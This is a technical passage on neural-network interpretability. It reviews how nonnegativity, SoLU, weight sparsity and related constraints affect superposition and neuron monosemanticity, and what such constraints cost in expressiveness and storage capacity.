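
### What became cleaner

Around 90 percent of the output dimensions were zero for any given image with the ReLU, compared with almost none without it. The images that activated a dimension also came from the same category much more often with the ReLU. An L1 penalty on an ordinary network's outputs did not have the same effect. With the loss shown above, the penalised network had 0.03 percent zeros on CIFAR-10, compared with 70 percent for the nonnegative network, and the penalised network was less accurate.

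Wang and colleagues also ran a test with known classes. They formed matching pairs from different images in the same CIFAR-10 category, which made the ten categories the latent classes. The nonnegative network concentrated most of its activity in ten dimensions, while the ordinary network spread its activity more evenly. This is good evidence that the constraint can align known classes with output dimensions when there are more dimensions than classes.

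In one setting, 86 of the 512 dimensions never responded to any image. Wang and colleagues describe these as lost capacity, though they may have been surplus, since the network can leave extra dimensions at zero. A modified training rule that let inactive dimensions keep learning helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it did worse than the plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs.

To measure how well the dimensions separate information, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each one says about the image that the others do not. They ranked the dimensions by this score and averaged the top ones. These are the results for ImageNet-100, multiplied by 100:

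| Dimensions included | Ordinary network | Nonnegative network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The nonnegative network's advantage is large for the best dimensions but disappears in the overall average. If that average covers all 2,048 outputs, the dimensions outside the top 100 score about 0.31 in the nonnegative network and 0.46 in the ordinary one. The constraint seems to have concentrated distinct information in a small group of dimensions and left less in the rest.

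Removing dimensions had a similar result. A linear classifier using all 2,048 outputs of the nonnegative network was 68.9 percent accurate, and it did equally well with only the 512 most active. With 512 chosen at random, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent. In the ordinary network, keeping 512 random outputs lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the information was spread more evenly.

A dimension can have a high separation score without being monosemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars scores well if no other neuron carries information about either. Wang and colleagues also used dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes with known features, to measure how much more each feature had in common with its best dimension than with its second best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constraint raised this difference from 0.037 to 0.065, which is still far from one dimension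 per feature.

### The constrained layer and the layer people use

The network in these experiments has two parts. An encoder, a standard image network called ResNet-18, processes the image. A smaller network called the projector turns the encoder's output into the activations that the loss compares. The projector ends with the ReLU, and all the measurements of zeros, consistency and separation above describe the projector's output. After training, users normally discard the projector and keep the encoder, and the standard accuracy tests also use only the encoder.

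| Data and loss | Layer read by a linear classifier | Ordinary | Nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | Encoder | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, InfoNCE | Encoder | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-100, InfoNCE | Encoder | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-100, InfoNCE | Projector | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10, loss shown above | Encoder | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, loss shown above | Projector | 85.4% | 86.2% |

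The encoder's accuracy gains show that the constraint affected its training, but they do not show that its neurons became cleaner. A linear classifier can undo any invertible mixing of its inputs, so it can be equally accurate whether each feature has its own neuron or the features all share neurons.

These results could mean that the constraint made the whole network represent classes more separately, and that this shows in the projector's output. Or the projector may have separated the classes by itself, while the encoder kept mixing features as before. The second explanation is plausible because the projector has 16,384 hidden neurons for ImageNet-100 and its weights can be negative. As in Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, a wide enough layer can give features their own neurons while its input still holds them in superposition.

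The layer widths support the same conclusion. The ResNet-18 encoder outputs 512 numbers, which the projector maps to 2,048. If more than 512 of those 2,048 outputs represented separate features that the encoder also represents as directions, the encoder would have to hold them in superposition, even if each output appeared to represent only one feature.

The measurements support a narrow version of the first reading, in which the constraint makes the best output dimensions less mixed, but they don't support extending it to the encoder. A standard ResNet-18 already ends with a ReLU followed by averaging, so the encoder's outputs were nonnegative in both networks. Repeating the consistency and separation measurements on the encoder's neurons and on earlier layers, with and without the constraint, would test the encoder directly. If its neurons were equally mixed in both cases, the sharing would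 have persisted outside the constrained layer.

Wang and colleagues also tried a supervised version without a projector, which applies a ReLU to the encoder's outputs and to the weights of the final classifier. On ImageNet-100, accuracy after training from scratch rose from 76.1 to 78.6 percent. The encoder's outputs were already nonnegative, and requiring nonnegative weights does not limit what a softmax classifier can compute. The constrained network can therefore compute exactly the same functions as the ordinary one, so the gain must come from how training proceeds. The researchers did not measure whether the encoder's neurons became more selective.

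### Accuracy with clean and noisy labels

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found no gain on ordinary data. The researchers trained linear classifiers on frozen features from both kinds of network, then repeated the test with some of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. They also included a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary network's features in the comparison.

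| Data | Wrong labels | Ordinary | Nonnegative | Ordinary plus sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 54.5% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

These features probably come from the projector, although the paper describes them as encoder features. The sparse autoencoder had 2,048 inputs, the width of the projector's output, and the ordinary network's 66.8 percent on ImageNet-100 matches the earlier projector result. If so, the paper did not reproduce the 2.1-point gain that Wang and colleagues reported for that layer.

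The advantage with noisy labels is large, but on ImageNet-100 most of it does not depend on the constraint, because the sparse autoencoder gave 11.5 of the 13.7 points without changing the network. A sparse description of the features seems to protect a classifier from bad labels even if the network still mixes those features as much as before.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the toy model, with 40 features in 20 dimensions and weights of either sign. They compared how well a version in superposition and one whose dimensions were all monosemantic identified the strongest feature in each input. The superposed version was more accurate with clean labels, and the monosemantic one was more accurate when 90 percent of the labels were wrong. But the monosemantic version represents only 20 of the 40 features, so its robustness came with the loss of the other 20.

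## Language models built to have cleaner neurons

In the image experiments, one layer became cleaner, but the rest of the network could still mix features. The same problem arises in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Each token in a transformer has its own residual stream. Attention layers move information between these streams, and MLP layers process each stream separately. The residual stream, like the toy model's hidden layer, has no special axes, so most attempts to build cleaner language models start with the MLP neurons.

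### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers. The usual function, GELU, is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x). It multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. The replacement uses softmax, so each multiplier depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

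The multipliers therefore satisfy a simplex constraint, but the weights and activations can still have either sign.

The neurons in a layer now compete with each other, as these rounded examples from the paper show:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

A strong signal on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. This is partly because softmax gives more weight to large inputs, but spreading also weakens the signal when the overall strength is the same. The inputs (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but the first keeps 71 percent of its length and the second keeps 25 percent. This creates pressure during training to put features on single neurons.

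On its own, the change made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. We would expect this if ordinary layers hold many features in superposition and SoLU suppresses the ones that are spread across many neurons.

### How LayerNorm brings suppressed features back

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU to keep the activations at a workable scale, and the drop in performance disappeared. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a list of activations, divides the result by its standard deviation, and usually applies a learned scale and offset. They later concluded that the added LayerNorm also allows superposition to return.

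In a layer of eight neurons, feature P could use one neuron at strength 2, and feature Q could use four other neurons at strength 1 each. Both inputs would then have length 2.

| Stage | P alone | Q alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One neuron at 2, seven at 0 | Four neurons at 1, four at 0 |
| After SoLU | One at 1.03, seven at 0 | Four at 0.18, four at 0 |
| After LayerNorm | One at 2.65, seven at −0.38 | Four at 1, four at −1 |

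After SoLU, P's neuron is more than five times as active as any of Q's. LayerNorm then divides each list by its standard deviation, which is much smaller for Q, so both lists end up with the same overall magnitude. Later weights can read Q about as easily as P. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm would see a clear signal for P and faint, scattered activity for Q.

Q stays large after LayerNorm only when no strong single-neuron feature is active. If P is also active, at strength 4, it determines most of the standard deviation, and the gap after LayerNorm between Q's neurons and the inactive ones falls from 2 to 0.04. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the model has two tiers of features, with neuron-aligned features dominating whenever they are present and the others having a large effect only when those are absent.

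LayerNorm also cancels the simplex constraint. The denominator of softmax is the same positive number for every neuron, and LayerNorm's output does not change when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number. Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

LayerNorm cancels the sum-to-one constraint, just as a gain can cancel one on weights, so the model's output is exactly what it would be without the constraint. The constraint changes only the activations researchers read before LayerNorm. Any real effect on the model must come from the exponential, which amplifies large inputs more than small ones, and from LayerNorm itself.

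With LayerNorm, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but showed no consistent difference on other tests. Training was less than 1 percent slower.

### How much cleaner the neurons were

Three of the researchers compared neurons by looking at about 20 text passages for each one, with the neuron's strongest activations highlighted. They spent one to two minutes per neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They did not know which model a neuron came from. The test covered five model sizes, with 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart.

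| Model | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap for the smaller models appeared at four sizes and is too large to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function. Its score was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

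Some of the neurons passed further checks. In a one-layer model, one neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Since a neuron in such a model affects the output directly, the researchers could read its effect from the weights. The neuron made tokens typical of base64 more likely and common English words less likely. The researchers also found many interpretable neurons in the early layers of larger models, where they had previously made almost no progress.

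But the ratings covered only strong activations, measured before LayerNorm, while spread-out features would appear as weak activations that LayerNorm amplifies. Elhage and colleagues therefore examined text that activated neurons at different strengths, both before and after LayerNorm. In the most careful check, one of them studied a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts, sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text.

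This is what relocated superposition would look like, but the check was weak. It covered one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which came from before LayerNorm and which from after. Other neurons seemed similar, but they were only examined informally. The check also did not show that the model uses these weak activations. Setting them to zero after LayerNorm and measuring the loss would have tested that.

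The other main evidence for relocation is the recovery in performance, which Elhage and colleagues call circumstantial. LayerNorm might have helped partly by fixing the scale of the activations, which is what they originally added it to do. Still, the algebra shows how suppressed features can return, performance recovered when those features could return, and unrelated activity appeared where the explanation predicts it. No other experiment on a language model documents relocation in as much detail.

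Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the ratings too. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs such as SoLU that push strong activations to be clean. SoLU also shrinks weak activations before raters see them. One rater, who was less willing than the others to ignore small activations, found a larger gap, judging about 20 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable. A stricter rater would find a larger gap if SoLU hides the activations that make ordinary neurons look mixed.

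### Nonnegativity inside a language model

SoLU allows negative activations. *Semi-Nonnegative GPT*, a 2025 workshop paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, instead imposes a nonnegativity constraint during a language model's main training phase. The constraint is meant to make each dimension represent one natural concept. The workshop's website has only the abstract, which reports sparse and orthogonal representations and strong performance on other tasks. The abstract gives no numbers and does not specify whether the constraint applies to weights or activations.

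The name suggests semi-nonnegative factorization, in which only one factor has to be nonnegative. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the model's final activations and that token's output vector. The table of scores for all contexts and tokens is therefore the product of two factors, the activations and the output vectors. The constraint probably applies only to the activations, as in non-negative contrastive learning.

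If so, the constraint alone would not remove superposition. The construction described earlier adds one dimension to make all the final activations nonnegative without changing any score. This would make the activations dense, so the reported sparsity suggests that training found a different solution. The reported orthogonality could be stronger evidence against superposition, because exactly orthogonal nonnegative directions cannot share a dimension. But the abstract does not specify which directions are orthogonal or how close to orthogonal they are, and other layers could still mix features.

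*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) constrains some of the weights in a language model. The aim is to protect the model against adversarial inputs, not to make its neurons cleaner. Parts of the model contain a small network with nonnegative weights and activation functions that never decrease, so raising one of the network's inputs can never lower any of its outputs. Training keeps each of these weights nonnegative by adjusting an unconstrained number v and using softplus(v) = log(1 + exp(v)) as the weight.

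Softplus is always above zero, so every neuron in this network receives at least a little of every input. A neuron could come close to representing a single input, but could never represent that input alone. A fixed matrix determines which directions enter the constrained network, and another maps its results back. Both matrices can have negative entries, so the model can still subtract before and after the constrained network.

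### Sparse weights of either sign

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the number of connections instead of their signs. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the model, again keeping the largest of either sign. Spreading a feature over many neurons would use up more of the model's few connections.

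The models learned to predict Python code. To test how cleanly the models separated their computations, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model was not relying on a copy elsewhere.

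One circuit closes strings with just nine connections. An early MLP layer contains a neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

The neuron that distinguishes single from double quotes works like an antipodal pair. Since one mark cannot be both single and double, the two signals never cancel. Banning negative activations would rule out this neuron, even though it is easy to understand and uses fewer connections. Sparse weights and nonnegativity can therefore favour different solutions.

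Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of a circuit to predict its mistakes. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and long lists did make the model fail. They also made ordinary models of similar ability fail.

Making a model sparser without changing its total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. Each neuron then has fewer connections, but the model also has more neurons to divide its features among. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra width, which is geometrically necessary for features to separate without loss. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero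 weights while keeping them interpretable. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability.

Some superposition seems to remain. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often spread over several units that also do other jobs, especially in complex tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that the model may need millions of dimensions instead of thousands. The models also have a dense table of scores for every pair of neighbouring tokens, which does some of the work the sparse layers would otherwise do. The table is easy to interpret because each entry links just two tokens, but it means that the sparse layers do not account for everything the model has learned.

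A circuit describes what a neuron does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions that hold across all the text a model was trained to predict. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs to describe when the weight matters. For the best program to pass, restoring the weight only where the program applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. The program also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

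| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights that passed about sixfold. Among the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions, roughly a quarter passed. Most nonzero weights still failed, though some had effects too small to measure well. A neuron may also be polysemantic even when all its weights have clear descriptions, if each of its four inputs brings in a different feature.

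### Were ordinary neurons already clean?

These designs assume that many ordinary neurons each respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity* for this reason. Cammarata notes that the median neuron in the small model studied there scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Cammarata now gives a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, a modern language model. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary checks, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

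Both poles matter because neurons in many recent language models multiply two signals:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The sum g acts as a gate, and u can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts the vector.

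When the poles are counted separately, a neuron that responds positively to one feature and negatively to an unrelated one has two clean poles, even though it is polysemantic and stores an antipodal pair. A layer of m neurons could therefore hold 2m features in superposition even if every pole responded to only one feature. This makes Cammarata's estimate compatible with antipodal pairs. It fits less well with codes in which each neuron carries many unrelated features of the same sign, which is the only kind of sharing possible in a toy model with nonnegative weights.

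The 90 percent figure also depends on judgement. Cammarata warns that it changes with how many weak activations one includes and with what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata regards as offshoots of one concept. Another neuron began by detecting "iy", then responded to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" might call them unrelated.

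In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9 percent. The loss should have risen substantially more if spread-out features depended on weak activations across the whole layer.

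The 2.9 percent damage is roughly equivalent to shrinking the model by a fifth to a third. This estimate comes from Elhage and colleagues' experiments, where a difference of about 0.01 in loss, out of a total between 1.6 and 3, corresponded to roughly 5 percent of model size. It is only a rough guide, because the models and texts differ and the Qwen model had no chance to adapt. Still, damage of that size is consistent with the weak activations carrying many minor features.

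The figure also leaves out an expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not alter. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 8 percent, when this expert is counted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that grouping similar tokens with k-means made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. Some of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore comes from which tokens reach a neuron, not from the neuron itself.

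Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A description of the neuron's main feature may be enough to pass this test, so the neuron could still have a second, rarer feature. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. They found that most neurons have one main role, but some are truly polysemantic.

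Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge neurons by what activates them or by what they contribute. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix software with scripture, but its output has the same effect in both cases. It promotes "John" through negative activations, and an automated description of the text that activates it does not mention John. The SoLU raters judged neurons only by their inputs, so they would probably have rejected a neuron like this one.

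A transformer with cleaner MLP neurons could still have superposition. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that features share dimensions in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The argument is that compression is more necessary in the residual stream, and that sharing in both places would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method for breaking a model's weights into components, yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons. The other studies don't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. This result comes closer to doing so, although a component need not correspond to one feature.

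If Linsefors is right, MLP neurons have little superposition for a constraint to remove. SoLU left the residual stream unconstrained. Gao and colleagues limited the connections that read from and write to it, which may be one reason their circuits became so compact.

### Information carried below zero

Negative signals also matter before the activation function. Unlike ReLU, SiLU preserves some differences between negative values of the gate g, returning −0.27 when g is −1 and −0.07 when g is −4. These values are separate from Cammarata's negative poles, because a neuron can have a strongly negative activation when its gate is positive and u is negative.

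Kong, Ning and colleagues (*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, 2025) tested whether models use negative gate values by setting them to zero in selected neurons, leaving positive values and all the weights unchanged. They chose neurons whose gate values were distributed least like a bell curve, because such neurons tend to respond very differently to similar inputs.

A small intervention did a great deal of damage. Changing 2 percent of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which means that they predicted text much less well. In Qwen3 8B, it took 5 percent. Random neurons had far less effect. For grammar tests, the models had to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one. These are the results for Llama:

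| Neurons whose negative gate values became zero | Grammar | Error on eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% least like a bell curve | Large drop in accuracy | About 4 points higher |
| A random 1% | Little change | No appreciable change |
| The 40% most like a bell curve | Mostly intact | About 11 points higher |

Kong and colleagues chose the last group to match the first group's overall effect on perplexity, so the loss of grammar does not simply reflect a weaker model. Most of the extra damage in the first group affected words and marks that give a sentence its structure, such as determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation.

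A description based only on strong positive activations would miss this, and an average over all weak activations might too. Doubling perplexity adds 0.69 to the loss, far more than the 2.9 percent rise that Tigges and colleagues measured. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different models and removed different signals. They show that small signals may matter little in most neurons and a great deal in a few.

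The damage is also a poor estimate of how much a nonnegativity constraint would harm a model trained with it from the start. Kong and colleagues altered finished models, which already depended on negative gate values. OPT, an older family of language models, uses ReLU and shows less structure in the negative range. A model trained with ReLU has to make the same grammatical distinctions with positive activations, and may spread them over more neurons.

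## What the constraints cost in capability

A network with nonnegative weights cannot compute some functions, whatever its size. Other functions need many more neurons, and a single neuron can store fewer arbitrary associations. Several remedies restore the lost ability, usually by letting the network subtract somewhere else, which may also let features share neurons again. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for networks with every weight constrained and the biases free. None of these studies counts features, so the link to superposition has to be inferred from the mathematics.

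### Outputs that can never fall

If a network has no negative weights and its activation function never decreases, it can compute only monotone functions, meaning that raising one input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. ReLU and most other common activation functions meet this condition. Raising an input can't lower any sum in the first layer, so it can't lower any activation there either, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Biases don't change this, because they only shift each sum by a fixed amount.

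NOT is therefore impossible, because its output has to fall from 1 to 0 as its input rises. So is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, use XOR to prove that networks without negative weights cannot approximate every function. Such a network's output for (1, 1) is at least as large as its output for (1, 0), but XOR requires it to be 1 lower. The network's worst error is therefore at least ½, which is no better than that of a network that always outputs ½.

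Wang, Powell and colleagues also describe which yes-or-no problems the constraints make impossible. With two inputs, the boundary between "yes" and "no" cannot slope upwards, form a closed loop or divide either answer into separate regions. The first restriction rules out detecting whether one pixel is brighter than its neighbour, a comparison that edge detection depends on.

They write that these limits extend to problems with several classes, but this isn't true of a classifier that picks the class with the highest score. Let

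h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If "yes" has the score h₁ and "no" has the score 2h₂ + ½, then "yes" scores higher for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and lower for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is XOR. No weight is negative, but comparing the scores amounts to subtracting one from the other, as in the softmax classifiers described earlier.

### ReLU networks also lose OR

ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input grows. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. The network is therefore convex, so its output can rise faster and faster along a straight line through the inputs but never level off.

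Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, illustrate this with the square root of x between 0 and 1. A nonnegative ReLU network of any size is off by at least 1/8 somewhere in that range, so it can do no better than the straight line x + 1/8. For the same reason, such a network cannot turn a graded signal into a presence indicator that stays at 1 however strong the signal becomes.

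Convexity does not rule out OR, because max(x₁, x₂) is convex and matches OR on all four on/off inputs. The obstacle is a related property called supermodularity, which means that switching on the second input adds at least as much when the first is already on. Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, applies a result by Helmbold and Long that every nonnegative ReLU network N satisfies

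N(1,1) − N(1,0) − N(0,1) + N(0,0) ≥ 0

For OR, the left-hand side is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

In a plain weighted sum, the second input adds the same amount whether or not the first is on, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero. ReLU passes on at least as much of an increase when it starts from a higher value, and without negative weights the first input cannot lower that starting value. Adding neurons with nonnegative weights preserves the inequality, so it holds in every layer.

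| Function | Smallest possible worst-case error | Correct after a final yes-or-no threshold? | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | Yes | h₂ |
| OR | ¼ | Yes | h₁ − h₂ |
| XOR | ½ | No | h₁ − 2h₂ |

The constraints rule out only an exact numerical output for OR. The sum ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼ is off by ¼ on every input, but thresholding it at ½ gives the correct answer.

The last column shows that a single negative outgoing weight restores both OR and XOR. The network computes them with mixed neurons, since each hidden neuron responds to both inputs. This is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as inputs. But negative outgoing weights can also restore the antipodal code when there are more features than neurons, as shown earlier.

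The constraints still allow the toy model's own task, which is to copy each feature to its own output. That function is monotone, convex and supermodular, so a nonnegative network with enough neurons can compute it perfectly. The constraints matter when features have to share neurons. If the cat and car features share neurons, for example, a good readout for cats would fall with evidence for a car, which a nonnegative readout can't do.

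### How many more neurons

Threshold units avoid the convexity problem. They output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a single unit can compute OR by outputting 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of nonnegative weights are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function, if the first three layers use threshold units and the last sums their outputs. An earlier construction needed d + 1 layers for d inputs.

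Two layers are enough for an unconstrained network, but not for a nonnegative one with two or more inputs. Suppose the output has to be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A unit that fires at (1, 1) must also fire at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which input has the larger weight. The units that raise the output by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1) therefore also raise the outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) by at least 1 in total. Those two outputs can't both be 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's example leaves out (0, 0), but a two-layer nonnegative network can fit the other three points with an output bias of −1 and two units, one for x₁ ≥ 1 and one for x₂ ≥ 1.

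For n data points that a monotone function can fit, their four-layer construction uses dn + 2n units. If the function's slope is at most L, approximating it to within ε takes

(d + 2)(L√d/ε)ᵈ

units. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten. The sign constraint isn't the only reason for this growth, since arbitrary functions of many inputs are expensive for unconstrained networks too.

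To fit some sets of n points, a threshold network with nonnegative weights needs at least n units in its first layer, however deep it is. Without the constraint, a two-layer network needs only on the order of n/d units to fit n points in general position, where d is the number of inputs, and deeper networks can do it with on the order of √n. For 10,000 points with 100 inputs each, this means at least 10,000 units with the constraint and on the order of 100 without it.

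The gap can also be exponential. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function that signed threshold networks can approximate to any fixed accuracy with a number of units polynomial in d. Any nonnegative threshold network that stays within ½ of the function needs at least e^(d^α) units, for some constant α > 0. The proof builds on logic-circuit results by Razborov, Tardos and others, who found monotone functions that small circuits can compute with NOT gates but that require extremely large circuits without them.

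Using subtraction in intermediate steps can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed, even if the final output never decreases as an input increases. Similarly, in matrix factorization, nonnegative rank can exceed ordinary rank by any amount. But the function in the theorem was constructed to show a large reduction in computation, and the theorem doesn't establish how often subtraction provides one in ordinary tasks.

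Threshold units, which make OR possible, also reduce interference between features that share neurons, without any negative weights. In the earlier code that stores six features on four neurons, features A and B share neuron 1. When both are on, neuron 1 reaches 2, and the readout wrongly shows C and D as on too. With threshold units, neuron 1 stays at 1, and the readout no longer shows C as on, though it still wrongly shows D.

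### One pattern per weight

Researchers usually measure storage with a perceptron, a single threshold neuron with N inputs that has to learn P random patterns, each labelled "yes" or "no" at random. Its capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which there is usually a set of weights that gets every label right.

Cover showed in the 1960s that the capacity is 2 if the weights can have either sign. For patterns in general position and a threshold of zero, the number of labellings that some choice of weights can produce is

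2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 2ᴾ labellings altogether, and at P = 2N the formula gives exactly half of them. For large N, the probability of success drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around this point.

Amit, Campbell and Wong found in 1989 that fixing the sign of every weight in advance halves the capacity, from 2 patterns per weight to 1, even though it leaves only one of the 2ᴺ possible combinations of signs for N weights. The size of the loss follows from Cover's formula. Each of the P patterns places one inequality on the weights, and so does each requirement that a weight be nonnegative, for a total of P + N inequalities. If the entries of the patterns are equally likely to be positive or negative, all combinations of signs are equivalent, and the formula applies with P + N in place of P.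 Half of the problems are then solvable when P + N = 2N, or P = N.

Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution*, relate capacity to how the weights are distributed. At capacity, unconstrained weights follow a bell curve, while nonnegative weights have a spike at zero and the positive half of a bell curve. If the weights are scaled so that their mean square is 1, the capacity is

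2 × (average slope of w(x))²

where w(x) is the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable x into the weights. For nonnegative weights at capacity, w(x) = √2 × max(0, x). The slope is √2 for half of the values of x and zero for the rest, so it averages 1/√2 and the capacity is 2 × ½ = 1. Half of the weights are exactly zero.

Weight sparsity reduces the number of connections, but each remaining weight still contributes to many patterns. A neuron with 1,000 nonnegative weights can store about 1,000 patterns using about 500 nonzero weights. If half of the inputs are on in each pattern, a pattern uses about 250 of these weights, and each weight contributes to about 500 patterns. The patterns are also random, so the neuron has no underlying features to separate.

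In the work described earlier, Baig and Stepanyants fixed both the sum of the absolute weights and their signs. If all the signs are positive, the allowed weights form a scaled simplex. As with ReLU neurons, fixing the total doesn't reduce capacity any further than fixing the signs does, if the neuron can rescale its threshold to match.

They found that sign constraints trade capacity for zeros at the same rate as cutting connections at random before learning. Other ways of setting half of the weights to zero lose much less:

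| How half of the weights become zero | Capacity |
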